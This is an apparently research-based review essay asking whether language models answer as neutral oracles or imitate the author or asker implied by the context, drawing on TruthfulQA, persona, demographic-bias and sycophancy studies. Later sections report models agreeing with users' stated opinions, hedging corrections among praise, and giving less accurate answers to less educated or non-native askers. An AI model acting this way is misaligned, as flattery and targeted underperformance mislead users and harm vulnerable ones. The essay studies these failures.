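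*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on requests that are impossible to carry out but contain so many numbers that they look like calculation problems, such as a plan that involves lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, spotting the problem and declining to go ahead 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible but went ahead anyway on 44% of the requests. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that a strong model had failed on.

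Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the relevant knowledge, since they could often state it once the surrounding task was removed. But they checked this only on cases where the model had already recognised the problem, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the model never mentioned it. They also report that a simple change to the prompt closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues give a reason to be wary of such fixes, as they found that one prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden obstacle but made it no better at telling these from questions without one.

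In October 2026, *Pushback in a Haystack* also examined whether readers notice when a model objects. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and tested seven models on them in five languages. They either asked directly whether a statement was true or asked for search terms or academic papers about it, as a student or professor might. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses to requests for search terms or papers, and most did so less often than when asked directly.

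Many of the objections were easy to miss. The responses to these requests averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback, and 29.4% of the responses mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. The researchers then had 300 people rate the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a response. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation with no affirmation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after reading one, participants rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time in English and 43.8% in German, compared with about 29% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a reliable effect, which the researchers did not expect.

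The readers were paid online workers rather than students preparing for an exam, and the statements covered difficult academic subjects. The result still matters to anyone who wants an oracle, because a model could pass a test for correcting false premises yet leave most of its readers misinformed.

Starting the response with "Wait a minute" made the models object more often. In English, some then objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true, so those models evidently already had the information they needed to object. The phrase also led to some objections to true statements.

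### Familiar text, missing ability or a guess at what was meant

A model that predicted perfectly might not make the riddle mistakes, even though the famous answer usually follows the famous words. Someone who writes out the horse riddle with the food 3 metres away has probably changed it on purpose, so the document is likely to continue with the answer that fits the change. A model that gives the old answer is treating a rare text as if it were the common one it resembles. Training does little to correct this, because altered riddles make up so little of the text. If an altered version becomes famous, as the car-wash question has, a later model may get it right by recalling that version instead.

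Models aren't always more accurate on familiar cases, though. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on the effects of real policies and finds no link between their accuracy and how often other researchers had cited the study behind each case. Models were right only 39% of the time about a very well-known experiment on fines for collecting children late from daycare. Reasoning step by step also helped less where the result was counter-intuitive. Citations are a poor measure of how often a result appears on the web, but the finding suggests that a model's general expectations can mislead it even when it has no particular text to copy.

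A more charitable explanation is that the model guesses what the asker meant. If 250 people sent a chatbot the altered horse riddle, and 200 of them had meant to send the original but misremembered it, the original's answer would be what 80% of them wanted. Many of the altered riddles also still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests there is something to explain. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically reasonable, but reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this riddle has one. If the model were only correcting for a likely slip, its response could also state that assumption and answer both versions.

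Models sometimes guess openly at what the asker wants. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a problem in which Alex's weight works out to 498 pounds, then adds a note that the dataset records it as 497. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all noticed the conflict. GPT-5.5 used the recorded figure in nine of ten attempts, Gemini in all ten, and Claude in only three. This is a single problem, and either reading is defensible, but it shows that models can notice the same conflict and still interpret the asker's intent differently.

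Giving an altered problem unfamiliar wording while keeping its logic would help tell the explanations apart. So would keeping the familiar wording and credibly assuring the model that every word is deliberate.

| Explanation | Unfamiliar wording | Familiar wording with the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar text draws out the old answer | Right | Often still wrong |
| The model can't solve the problem | Wrong | Wrong |
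| The model guesses that the asker meant the original | Right | Right |

Malek and colleagues made the first change, which raised scores by 5 to 19 points depending on the model. The models still got some problems wrong, from 20% for o3 to 52% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and inability can explain at most these remaining mistakes. Yan and colleagues made the second change by telling models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. The average gap narrowed only from 52 points to 47, so guessing at typos doesn't seem to be the main cause. But 32 of the 158 altered problems have no solution, and the guarantee may have encouraged the models to look for one.

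Neither team made both changes to the same problems, so their results can't show how much each explanation contributes. Both teams also tested chat models, which provide only indirect evidence about pure prediction. It would be harder to assure a base model that a problem is meant literally, because the assurance would be just another part of the document, and riddles that come with such an assurance often contain a trick.

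## Do answers follow the author the context implies?

A model can answer the exact question it receives and still answer as a badly informed writer would. If its answers are averages over possible authors, its factual claims should change when the context suggests a conspiracy theorist rather than a professor, whereas an oracle's would stay the same.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to superstition. They wanted to separate mistakes caused by poor prediction from those caused by good prediction. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone would write 14812, so a better predictor should make that mistake less often. But many people write that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues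 call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the training text, and a better predictor should produce more of these.

TruthfulQA uses questions chosen to be hard for one model, the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The first drafts were tested on that model, and those it consistently got right were discarded, which left 437. Another 380 were then written without this test. A score on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't estimate how often a model is wrong in general.

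Larger models did worse. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions and the largest to 20.4%, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts empty answers and "no comment" as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% to 18.2%, so the main change was that specific false answers replaced vague ones. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers weren't possible, so vagueness can't explain the whole drop.

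Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd wording caused the false answers. They changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for instance by asking where chocolate chip cookies come from instead of where fortune cookies come from. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. Most of the false answers therefore seem to come from the misconceptions.

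For the largest GPT-3, a base model, the researchers also varied the text before the question. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| Text before the question | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary trivia answers | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| None | 28.9 | 23.4 |
| A blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| A chat between two users | 47.5 | 23.3 |
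| Answers by "Professor Smith" | 58.1 | 21.4 |

The professor gave more than four times as many true answers as the conspiracy theorist, but much of the difference comes from declining to answer. The professor's introduction includes instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Counting only answers that were both true and informative, the professor gave about twice as many as the conspiracy theorist but slightly fewer than the unknown blogger. The trivia answers are a poor baseline because the researchers had used them when selecting questions that GPT-3 failed. The base model gave a smaller share of true and informative answers when the context implied a bad author, but none of the authors raised that share above 24%.

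By early 2022, several newer models had scored better, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. WebGPT did best but was still well below the human score. Anthropic's model can be compared before and after post-training that taught it to behave as if a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Larger versions still did worse without this training, but with it, scores rose with size among the largest versions.

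The trend can also reverse without post-training. DeepMind's Gopher, which had more carefully filtered training text, improved with size among its largest versions. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness fell with size and then rose again. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may score high only because its training text included them.

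### Truthful writers as a group

No writer is right about everything, so a model can't become truthful on every subject by imitating one reliable source. In their persona hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues propose that a model could instead recognise truthful writers as a group by the features they share, but only if such features exist.

The paper's classifier, which predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, was only modestly accurate, but it improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. It also beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so its accuracy didn't come only from recognizing easy subjects.

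Fine-tuning had larger effects. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on either true or false answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the other 164 and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Training answers | TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | TruthfulQA (human judges) | Other misconceptions (human judges) |
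|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer a question about the climate, so the gain must come from something the questions have in common. Ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering can't be the reason. Training may have moved Alpaca towards the truthful group. Alpaca may also have learned a habit of answering "no", since the researchers acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false and "no" is often the right answer.

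The results on the other collection do not rule out the second explanation. True answers raised the score there by only 5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. False answers lowered it by more than 23. It was apparently easier to make Alpaca resemble a misinformed writer than a well-informed one.

To test whether the training text has to contain such groups, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on invented arithmetic. Each operation had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. Every equation began with a label naming its source. In one version of the text, reliable sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operation, and unreliable ones at most 20%. In the other, each of the main sources was right about some operations and wrong about others. They then tested the networks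 on a fourth operation, using sources that had appeared in training with only three.

When the text contained groups, the network tended to use the true meaning for the most reliable of these sources and the false meaning for the least reliable. Without groups, it tended to use the false meaning even for the most reliable source. The training source most similar to that source happened to be wrong about the fourth operation.

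The researchers also trained classifiers on the network's internal activity just before it answered. For the least reliable source, these recovered the true answer 92.7% of the time and the false answer 96.4% of the time. Control classifiers, trained to recover the answer to an unrelated operation, succeeded 47.8% and 24.6% of the time. The network apparently computed both answers and selected one based on the source. If large models do the same, post-training may only need to change which answer they output.

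The researchers picked the true meanings at random, so the network could learn only that its sources fall into two groups, much as in Andreas's encyclopaedia. These results therefore don't show that it had learned what is true. A model trained on real text might recognise the truthful group by its formal style, and would then treat a falsehood in the style of a medical journal as truthful. Joshi and colleagues leave open which features real models use.

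### Expert personas

More recent experiments specify the author directly, usually with a line such as "You are an expert in biology" in the system prompt. Such a line can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. It may hint at the subject or act as a request to take more care. Separating these effects requires comparing several prompts.

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, made this comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 questions from nine science tests. The model answered each question under five system prompts:

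- the sentence "You are a helpful assistant"
- one sentence giving the model a matching profession
- a long guide to scientific rigour that named no field
- a long profile of an unrelated profession
- a long profile of the matching profession, such as a cardiologist for a question about the heart.

The profiles were typically about 2,500 words long and covered a profession's methods, tools and common mistakes. With the matching profile, the model scored 0.6 percentage points lower than with the plain sentence (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). It also scored 0.5 points lower than with the one-sentence profession, 0.9 lower than with the general guide and 0.3 lower than with the unrelated profession. Neither the expert's identity nor pages of the expert's advice made this model's answers more accurate.

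Some tests were too easy to show a gain, since the model scored above 90% on the chemistry questions under every prompt. But the largest test left plenty of room for improvement, and the model scored 71.4% with the plain sentence and 72.2% with the profile, a difference that could be chance.

Kassis also tested the model on 60 bioinformatics problems that required software tools. It solved 56.7% with the plain sentence and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile, but this gap isn't evidence that an expert profile makes the model's answers worse. The software sent the long profile again at every step, so those runs reached their token limit sooner. Among the first set of runs that finished, success rates were almost identical, at 87.8% and 87.9%.

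Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss when they tested six older or smaller models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a maths persona. Imitating an expert should not make a model know less. The researchers suggest instead that the extra text makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

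The same personas improved the format and tone of many answers. Two models trained on another model's written reasoning scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, whether or not its expertise matched the question. This improvement seems to come from the longer prompt rather than the speaker it describes.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine post-trained open models on 27 tasks, including TruthfulQA. Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. The clearest gains came from personas that another model had written after seeing the question. A persona such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" also indicates which mathematics is relevant, so the gain may come from that hint rather than from the change of speaker. Fixed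 personas, such as an expert in maths, had no significant effect on average.

The researchers also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. In 14% to 59% of the tasks, the worst of these details significantly lowered the score, in some cases by almost 30 points. Picking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the problem, but a separate analysis without this selection also found a significant average drop. A model whose accuracy depends on a stated favourite colour fails the test on authors, but the failure is hard to explain as imitation, since people's favourite colours have no noticeable connection to how well they do algebra.

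*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares ten personas on the same questions, which helps separate the effect of having a persona from the effect of who it is. All ten raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, by between 8.1 and 12.8 points, and the professor persona helped most. For this model, having a persona therefore mattered more than the choice of persona, which made a difference of less than 5 points. The paper interprets the gain as a push to answer more carefully. On frontier models, the choice of persona made a difference of at most 0.8 points.

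Results on open-ended questions are similar. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, and reports that personas made little difference overall but greatly changed how the answers were communicated. Personas did best where people wanted advice, as in medicine and psychology. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects on accuracy in earlier studies as small, variable and hard to predict.

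These null results fit two explanations. Post-training may have already put nearly all the weight on well-informed speakers, so naming another one changes little. In the earlier example of careful and casual writers, raising the share of careful writers from 97% to 99% adds only about 1 point. Alternatively, the model's facts may no longer depend on the speaker at all. Testing a badly informed persona would better distinguish them, because it should lower accuracy sharply if the facts do depend on the speaker.

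### Novice personas

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six post-trained models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The lowest-scoring model answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5.4 97.4%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Since no score can exceed 100%, the persona can't have lowered Gemini's by more than 1.5 percentage points.

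The request for a "typical" pupil may explain part of this. If most pupils get a question right, the right answer is the typical one, so a model that predicts the most common answer each time should score above the pupils' average. The passages also contained the answers, so the result is more about reading than factual knowledge.

Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' results by having the model extract a few points from each passage and answer from those alone. This limits the information the model can use, whereas the persona only describes someone who would understand less of the passage.

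Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, looked for smaller leaks of information in five versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. They had poorly informed personas rate obscure real items, such as psyllium husk, and invented twins with similar names, such as "psyllyer humb". In the main version, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. The researchers asked two of the models 96 times each whether the persona knew a real item, and the answer was never yes. But on a seven-point scale, all five models rated real items with a good record higher than their twins, by 0.32 points on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41).

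Some of this gap could come from the names, which the researchers couldn't match perfectly. But household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their twins, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected facts about the items, not just how familiar their names sounded. Asking a character what it knows is therefore a poor way to check what information affects its answers.

The persona still affected the ratings much more than these leaks did. In another version of the experiment, the favourable real items averaged 5.51 under an expert persona and 3.89 under the poorly informed ones. Ratings are partly opinion, and a persona may change opinions more easily than answers to questions about a text.

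*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base and post-trained models both struggle to leave out information that a persona wouldn't have. Base models can reproduce many typical human errors, but usually make them less often than people do.

This may seem to conflict with the finding that the conspiracy theorist prompt made GPT-3's answers worse. But GPT-3 was a base model prompted with examples of the conspiracy theorist's answers, whereas Balog and Bakken only described a pupil to post-trained models. Either the type of model or the type of prompt could explain the gap. Testing a base model and its post-trained version with both kinds of prompt would show which one matters.

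### Careless code

Code can also suggest an author, since a file full of mistakes suggests a careless programmer. A pure predictor should continue it with more mistakes, even if it could write the correct line. Here the mistakes are only in the prompt, unlike in post-training on insecure code, which can change a model's behaviour well beyond programming.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a test in which models completed single lines in 546 pieces of code. GPT-3.5 wrote the correct line 45.4% of the time in ordinary code, but only 22.9% of the time in bug-prone code. There, 32.6% of its completions were buggy, and about half of those matched the known bug exactly. Averaged over the models, correct and buggy completions were about equally common in bug-prone code.

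One would expect this result if the model were continuing the work of a careless author. But programmers probably make more mistakes on difficult lines, so the model may have failed because the lines were difficult. The known bug might also be an easy mistake to make at that point, whoever wrote the surrounding code. A better test would keep the missing line the same and change only the quality of the code before it. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current assistant might be more likely to detect the earlier bugs and avoid repeating them.

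### Writers from another period

Someone writing in 1850 couldn't have known about antibiotics. If a model's answers follow the implied author, it should give an outdated answer to a question in a document that looks old. An oracle's answer wouldn't depend on the document's apparent age unless the question was about what people believed at the time.

Prompts seem to have little effect even on style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that giving a modern model examples of old prose did not make its writing fit the period. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples worked better, producing text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. This matches two results from earlier sections. Stating a date hardly changed the year implied by a model's verbs, and fine-tuning a model on old bird names made it answer as if it were in the 19th century, while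 only putting the names in the prompt did not.

A model could write modern prose and still give outdated answers, so style is an imperfect guide to facts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests more than style, using questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, while commercial models did best when they had to write an answer. Reasoning models could usually identify their own answers as weak, so they were better at judging what fits a period than at producing it. No model represented the past fully convincingly.

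The surest way to keep facts from after a given date out of a model's answers is to train it only on text from before that date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, distinguishes models trained this way from modern models fine-tuned to sound old, which still contain later information.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To check the cutoff, they measured the probabilities that various models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the modern Llama-3.1-8B showed little change across the period.

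The restriction lowers accuracy on easy science questions. The base version of TypewriterLM scored 43.3% on a set of them, compared with 77.4% for the smaller modern base model Qwen3-4B. Part of the gap is because TypewriterLM had much less text to learn from, and part is because some questions assume modern science or vocabulary.

Post-training can also teach modern facts to a model trained on old text, because present-day people or models write the example answers. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built the answers from pre-1913 passages and allowed only words from the passage plus a short list of common function words.

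Even a strict cutoff is hard to enforce. Scanned books contain later library stamps and catalogue notes, which Luo and colleagues had to filter out. They report that Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, could name who was US president in 1936.

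## Do answers change with who seems to be asking?

In a chat, the user writes much of the text before an answer, and that text contains clues to the user's schooling, country and opinions. An oracle would give every user the same fact, but a pure predictor should use these clues, because different people ask in different places and get replies from different writers. Suppose that careful writers give 30% of the replies to a question in polished English but only 15% of the replies to the same question in halting English. If careful writers are right 95% of the time and casual ones 40%, as before, the probability of a right answer falls from 56.5% for the polished question to about 48% for the halting one.

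### Questions whose answer depends on the asker

Some answers should change with the asker. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from someone in Hanover, New Hampshire, who works over 40 hours a week without overtime pay and asks whether this is illegal. Someone in another country might need a different answer, because the law depends on the place. But since the asker's race doesn't affect the law, a model shouldn't change its answer when only the asker's name changes, even if the new name suggests a different race.

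Changes in advice are harder to classify. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) takes questions from an eating-disorder forum and adds user biographies that vary in vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race. A sensible reply about dieting may depend on the asker's weight, so a different reply isn't necessarily a mistake. The clearest tests therefore use questions with one right answer, such as how many calories are in an apple, or state everything relevant in the question so that nothing else about the asker should matter.

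### Invented biographies

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three post-trained models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The models answered TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form and 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The researchers put a short first-person biography of the asker before each question. One asker is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another, Jimmy, is from a small town in Texas and had little schooling. A third, Alexei, is from a Russian village and writes imperfect English. As a control, the models also answered every question with no biography.

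On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower than in the control for less educated askers and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude scored significantly lower for less educated askers. Llama's drop was significant only for non-native speakers, and only at a weak threshold (p < 0.1). GPT-4's small decreases for less educated askers were not significant.

These biographies differ in hobbies and writing style as well as education. The researchers therefore wrote two pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian, in which only the education changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

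| Biography | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 96.2 | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 79.9 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 79.1 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 80.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
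| Iranian, less educated | 80.2 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

None of GPT-4's scores differed significantly from the control. Claude's science score fell 26 points when the biography described the less educated Iranian, and less than one point when it described the more educated one. Every biography lowered Llama's science score, and the educated American's lowered it more than the uneducated American's, but three of the four significantly raised its TruthfulQA score. For Llama, having a biography apparently mattered more than whom it described, much as a stated favourite colour changed some models' accuracy in the persona experiments.

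GPT-4's result also depends on how the biographies are worded. With another set of less educated biographies, from the United States, Iran and China, its science score fell by a significant 2 to 3 points. When the asker was highly educated, nationality made little difference to GPT-4 or Llama. Claude did worse for educated Iranians, but on TruthfulQA it did better for educated Chinese askers than with no biography.

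Some of Claude's replies suggest that it confused the asker with itself. Asked about amniotic eggs, Claude wrote in a country dialect that its schooling had covered more practical things and that its expertise was in car repair and whittling, which are Jimmy's skills. The biography is in the first person and comes just before the question, so a model can take it as a description of the character who should answer. To that extent, the experiment measures the effect of who seems to be answering rather than who seems to be asking. In other replies Claude clearly addressed the asker, as when it gave Alexei the right answer about bar graphs in imitation Russian English.

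The researchers acknowledge that their biographies, mostly written by a language model, may exaggerate the effect by caricaturing people. They compare their setup to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about users for use in later conversations. Those details are usually plainer than Jimmy's account of himself, and their wording makes the model less likely to treat the description of the user as its own role.

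The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of questions correctly on the knowledge test MMLU in standard English. When the questions imitated the English of Arabic, French, German and Japanese speakers, it scored between 68.8% and 73.7%. Even a high rate of typing errors in standard English lowered its score by only about 5 points. The drop with imitated second-language English is large for a recent model, but some of it may come from the rewording, which can remove a detail that the answer depends on. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the questions the same and changing only who seemed to be asking.

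Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on writing tasks, using about 191,000 variants of real requests. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the request, though not its misspellings, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent. Some of this mirroring could be legitimate, since someone who asks for help with a letter may want it in their own style, but that reason doesn't justify a wrong answer to an exam question.

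### Identity in an earlier conversation

People reveal things about themselves as they talk to a chatbot, even though they rarely introduce themselves. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between language models and people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. The researchers added the same new question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers that two post-trained models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave to different groups.

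The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, salaries, and facts about politically charged subjects. One of the political questions was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. A doctor checked that the right medical advice didn't depend on who was asking. The salary questions stated the job, location, education and experience.

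In some applications, both models' answers showed statistically significant differences between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Older users were more likely to get politically conservative answers and less likely to hear that they should see a doctor. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues compared the probability of each answer, so a difference could be significant without "yes" becoming "no". With thousands of conversations, even a fall from 62% to 60% can be significant. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, which are the easiest to shift. Chance alone would make about 5% of questions look significant, so the effect is real, but the share of questions with significant differences is a poor measure of its size. The largest average salary difference was just over $400.

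*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the effect in three other models, the newest being Qwen3.6 27B, and compared their answers rather than probabilities. Even between the groups that differed most, at most two of 50 yes-or-no questions had different answers, and average salary recommendations differed by no more than $883.

Differences between individual conversations were far larger, up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers. The topic of conversation predicted these differences better than the user's demographic group did. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or job hunting. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. The models' answers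 therefore still vary between users, but mostly not because the models have inferred the user's age or ethnicity. Even Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed most of these characteristics from a conversation no more accurately than always naming the most common group would.

Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B health, salary and legal questions, signalling the user's race through a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement or African American English. Changing the signal altered the pattern of answers more than changing the race did. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals gave opposite results about which race got more favourable answers. A study that used only names could therefore report a bias against Black users where one that used dialect would report a bias in their favour.

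OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect alone that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other tested model's. So a model's answers can depend on how a sentence is written without the model estimating who wrote it. In that case, "perceived asker" is a misleading description, even though the asker still gets a different answer.

GPT-5.2's yes-or-no answers on health and law differed by less than half a percentage point between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White. But it recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it took the user to be Black.

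### Who invented the radio?

The language of a question is another clue to who is asking, and users cannot leave it out. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven post-trained models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. They collected about 75,900 responses in twelve languages in June 2026. The table shows how often the responses named each person.

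| Person | Invention | In the language linked to the claim (%) | In other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85 (Russian) | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | 98 (Chinese) | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | 81 (Portuguese) | 66 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89 (Italian) | 83 |
| The Wright brothers | Aeroplane | 99 (English) | 98 |

Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that person by about 80%, after controlling for answer length, question form and the claimant's prominence. The effect was concentrated among the less famous claimants. English speakers rarely miss the Wright brothers in any language, but they miss Popov about half the time.

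These disputes have no single right answer, and a response can name Popov without saying that he was first. Most responses acknowledged the dispute, and only 4.6% presented one person as the undisputed inventor, so an English speaker who doesn't hear about Popov has usually received an incomplete answer rather than a false one. The omission matters more for insulin, where 23.6% of responses named a single discoverer. Responses were also less likely to give only one side as settled fact when the question offered two names (3.1%) than when it offered none (11.2%).

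We would expect this result from prediction, since people who write in Russian are more likely to mention Popov. But the amount of text about a person doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the effect hardly shrank when the researchers allowed for the length of each person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. Wikipedia is a poor stand-in for everything written in a language, so other differences in the training text could still contribute to the effect. The models also nearly always answered in the language of the question. Asking in Russian and requiring an English answer would show whether the question's language alone is enough to make a model name Popov.

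Asking in a country's own language doesn't generally make answers about that country more accurate. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models did best in Western languages even on questions about non-Western nations. A lower score in one language may simply reflect weaker command of that language, and this gap can close. *KatotohananQA* (2025), a Filipino version of TruthfulQA, reports average scores of 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino, but GPT-5 scored the same in both.

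### Agreement with the user

An asker can also state an opinion. A model is called sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human preferences neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. They also found that models were more likely to endorse misconceptions when the prompt described the user as very uneducated. That finding inspired the biography experiment, but the test used only TruthfulQA and didn't include a prompt without a user description for comparison.

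In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. People and reward models often preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user, so preference training seemed the likely cause. Early results on base models were mixed. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's large PaLM base models, while the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or none.

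Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the conflict by separating how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities without the suggestion and p its probabilities with it. For the model's own answer a and a suggested answer x,

gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

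gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = gap₀ − gap

The answer can change to the suggested answer x only if the push toward x is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 60% to the right answer and 20% to the suggested wrong answer, a gap of 1.1 in natural logarithms. Another assigns them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's. Counting changed answers would make the second model seem less influenced by the suggestion, even though the push was the same for both.

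Yao and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, including base models and their post-trained versions, on multiple-choice questions. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question and varied who said it. Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. For example, a professor influenced them more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training usually preserved the ranking of speakers but made the models much less likely to change their answers.

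An oracle should treat expert testimony as evidence, so giving weight to a professor's answer isn't in itself a failure. But the models shifted further toward an answer when the user insisted on it than when a professor stated it, which is hard to defend as weighing evidence. Simply mentioning an option, with "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the professor's effect. Much of the apparent deference may be a predictor's ordinary tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared.

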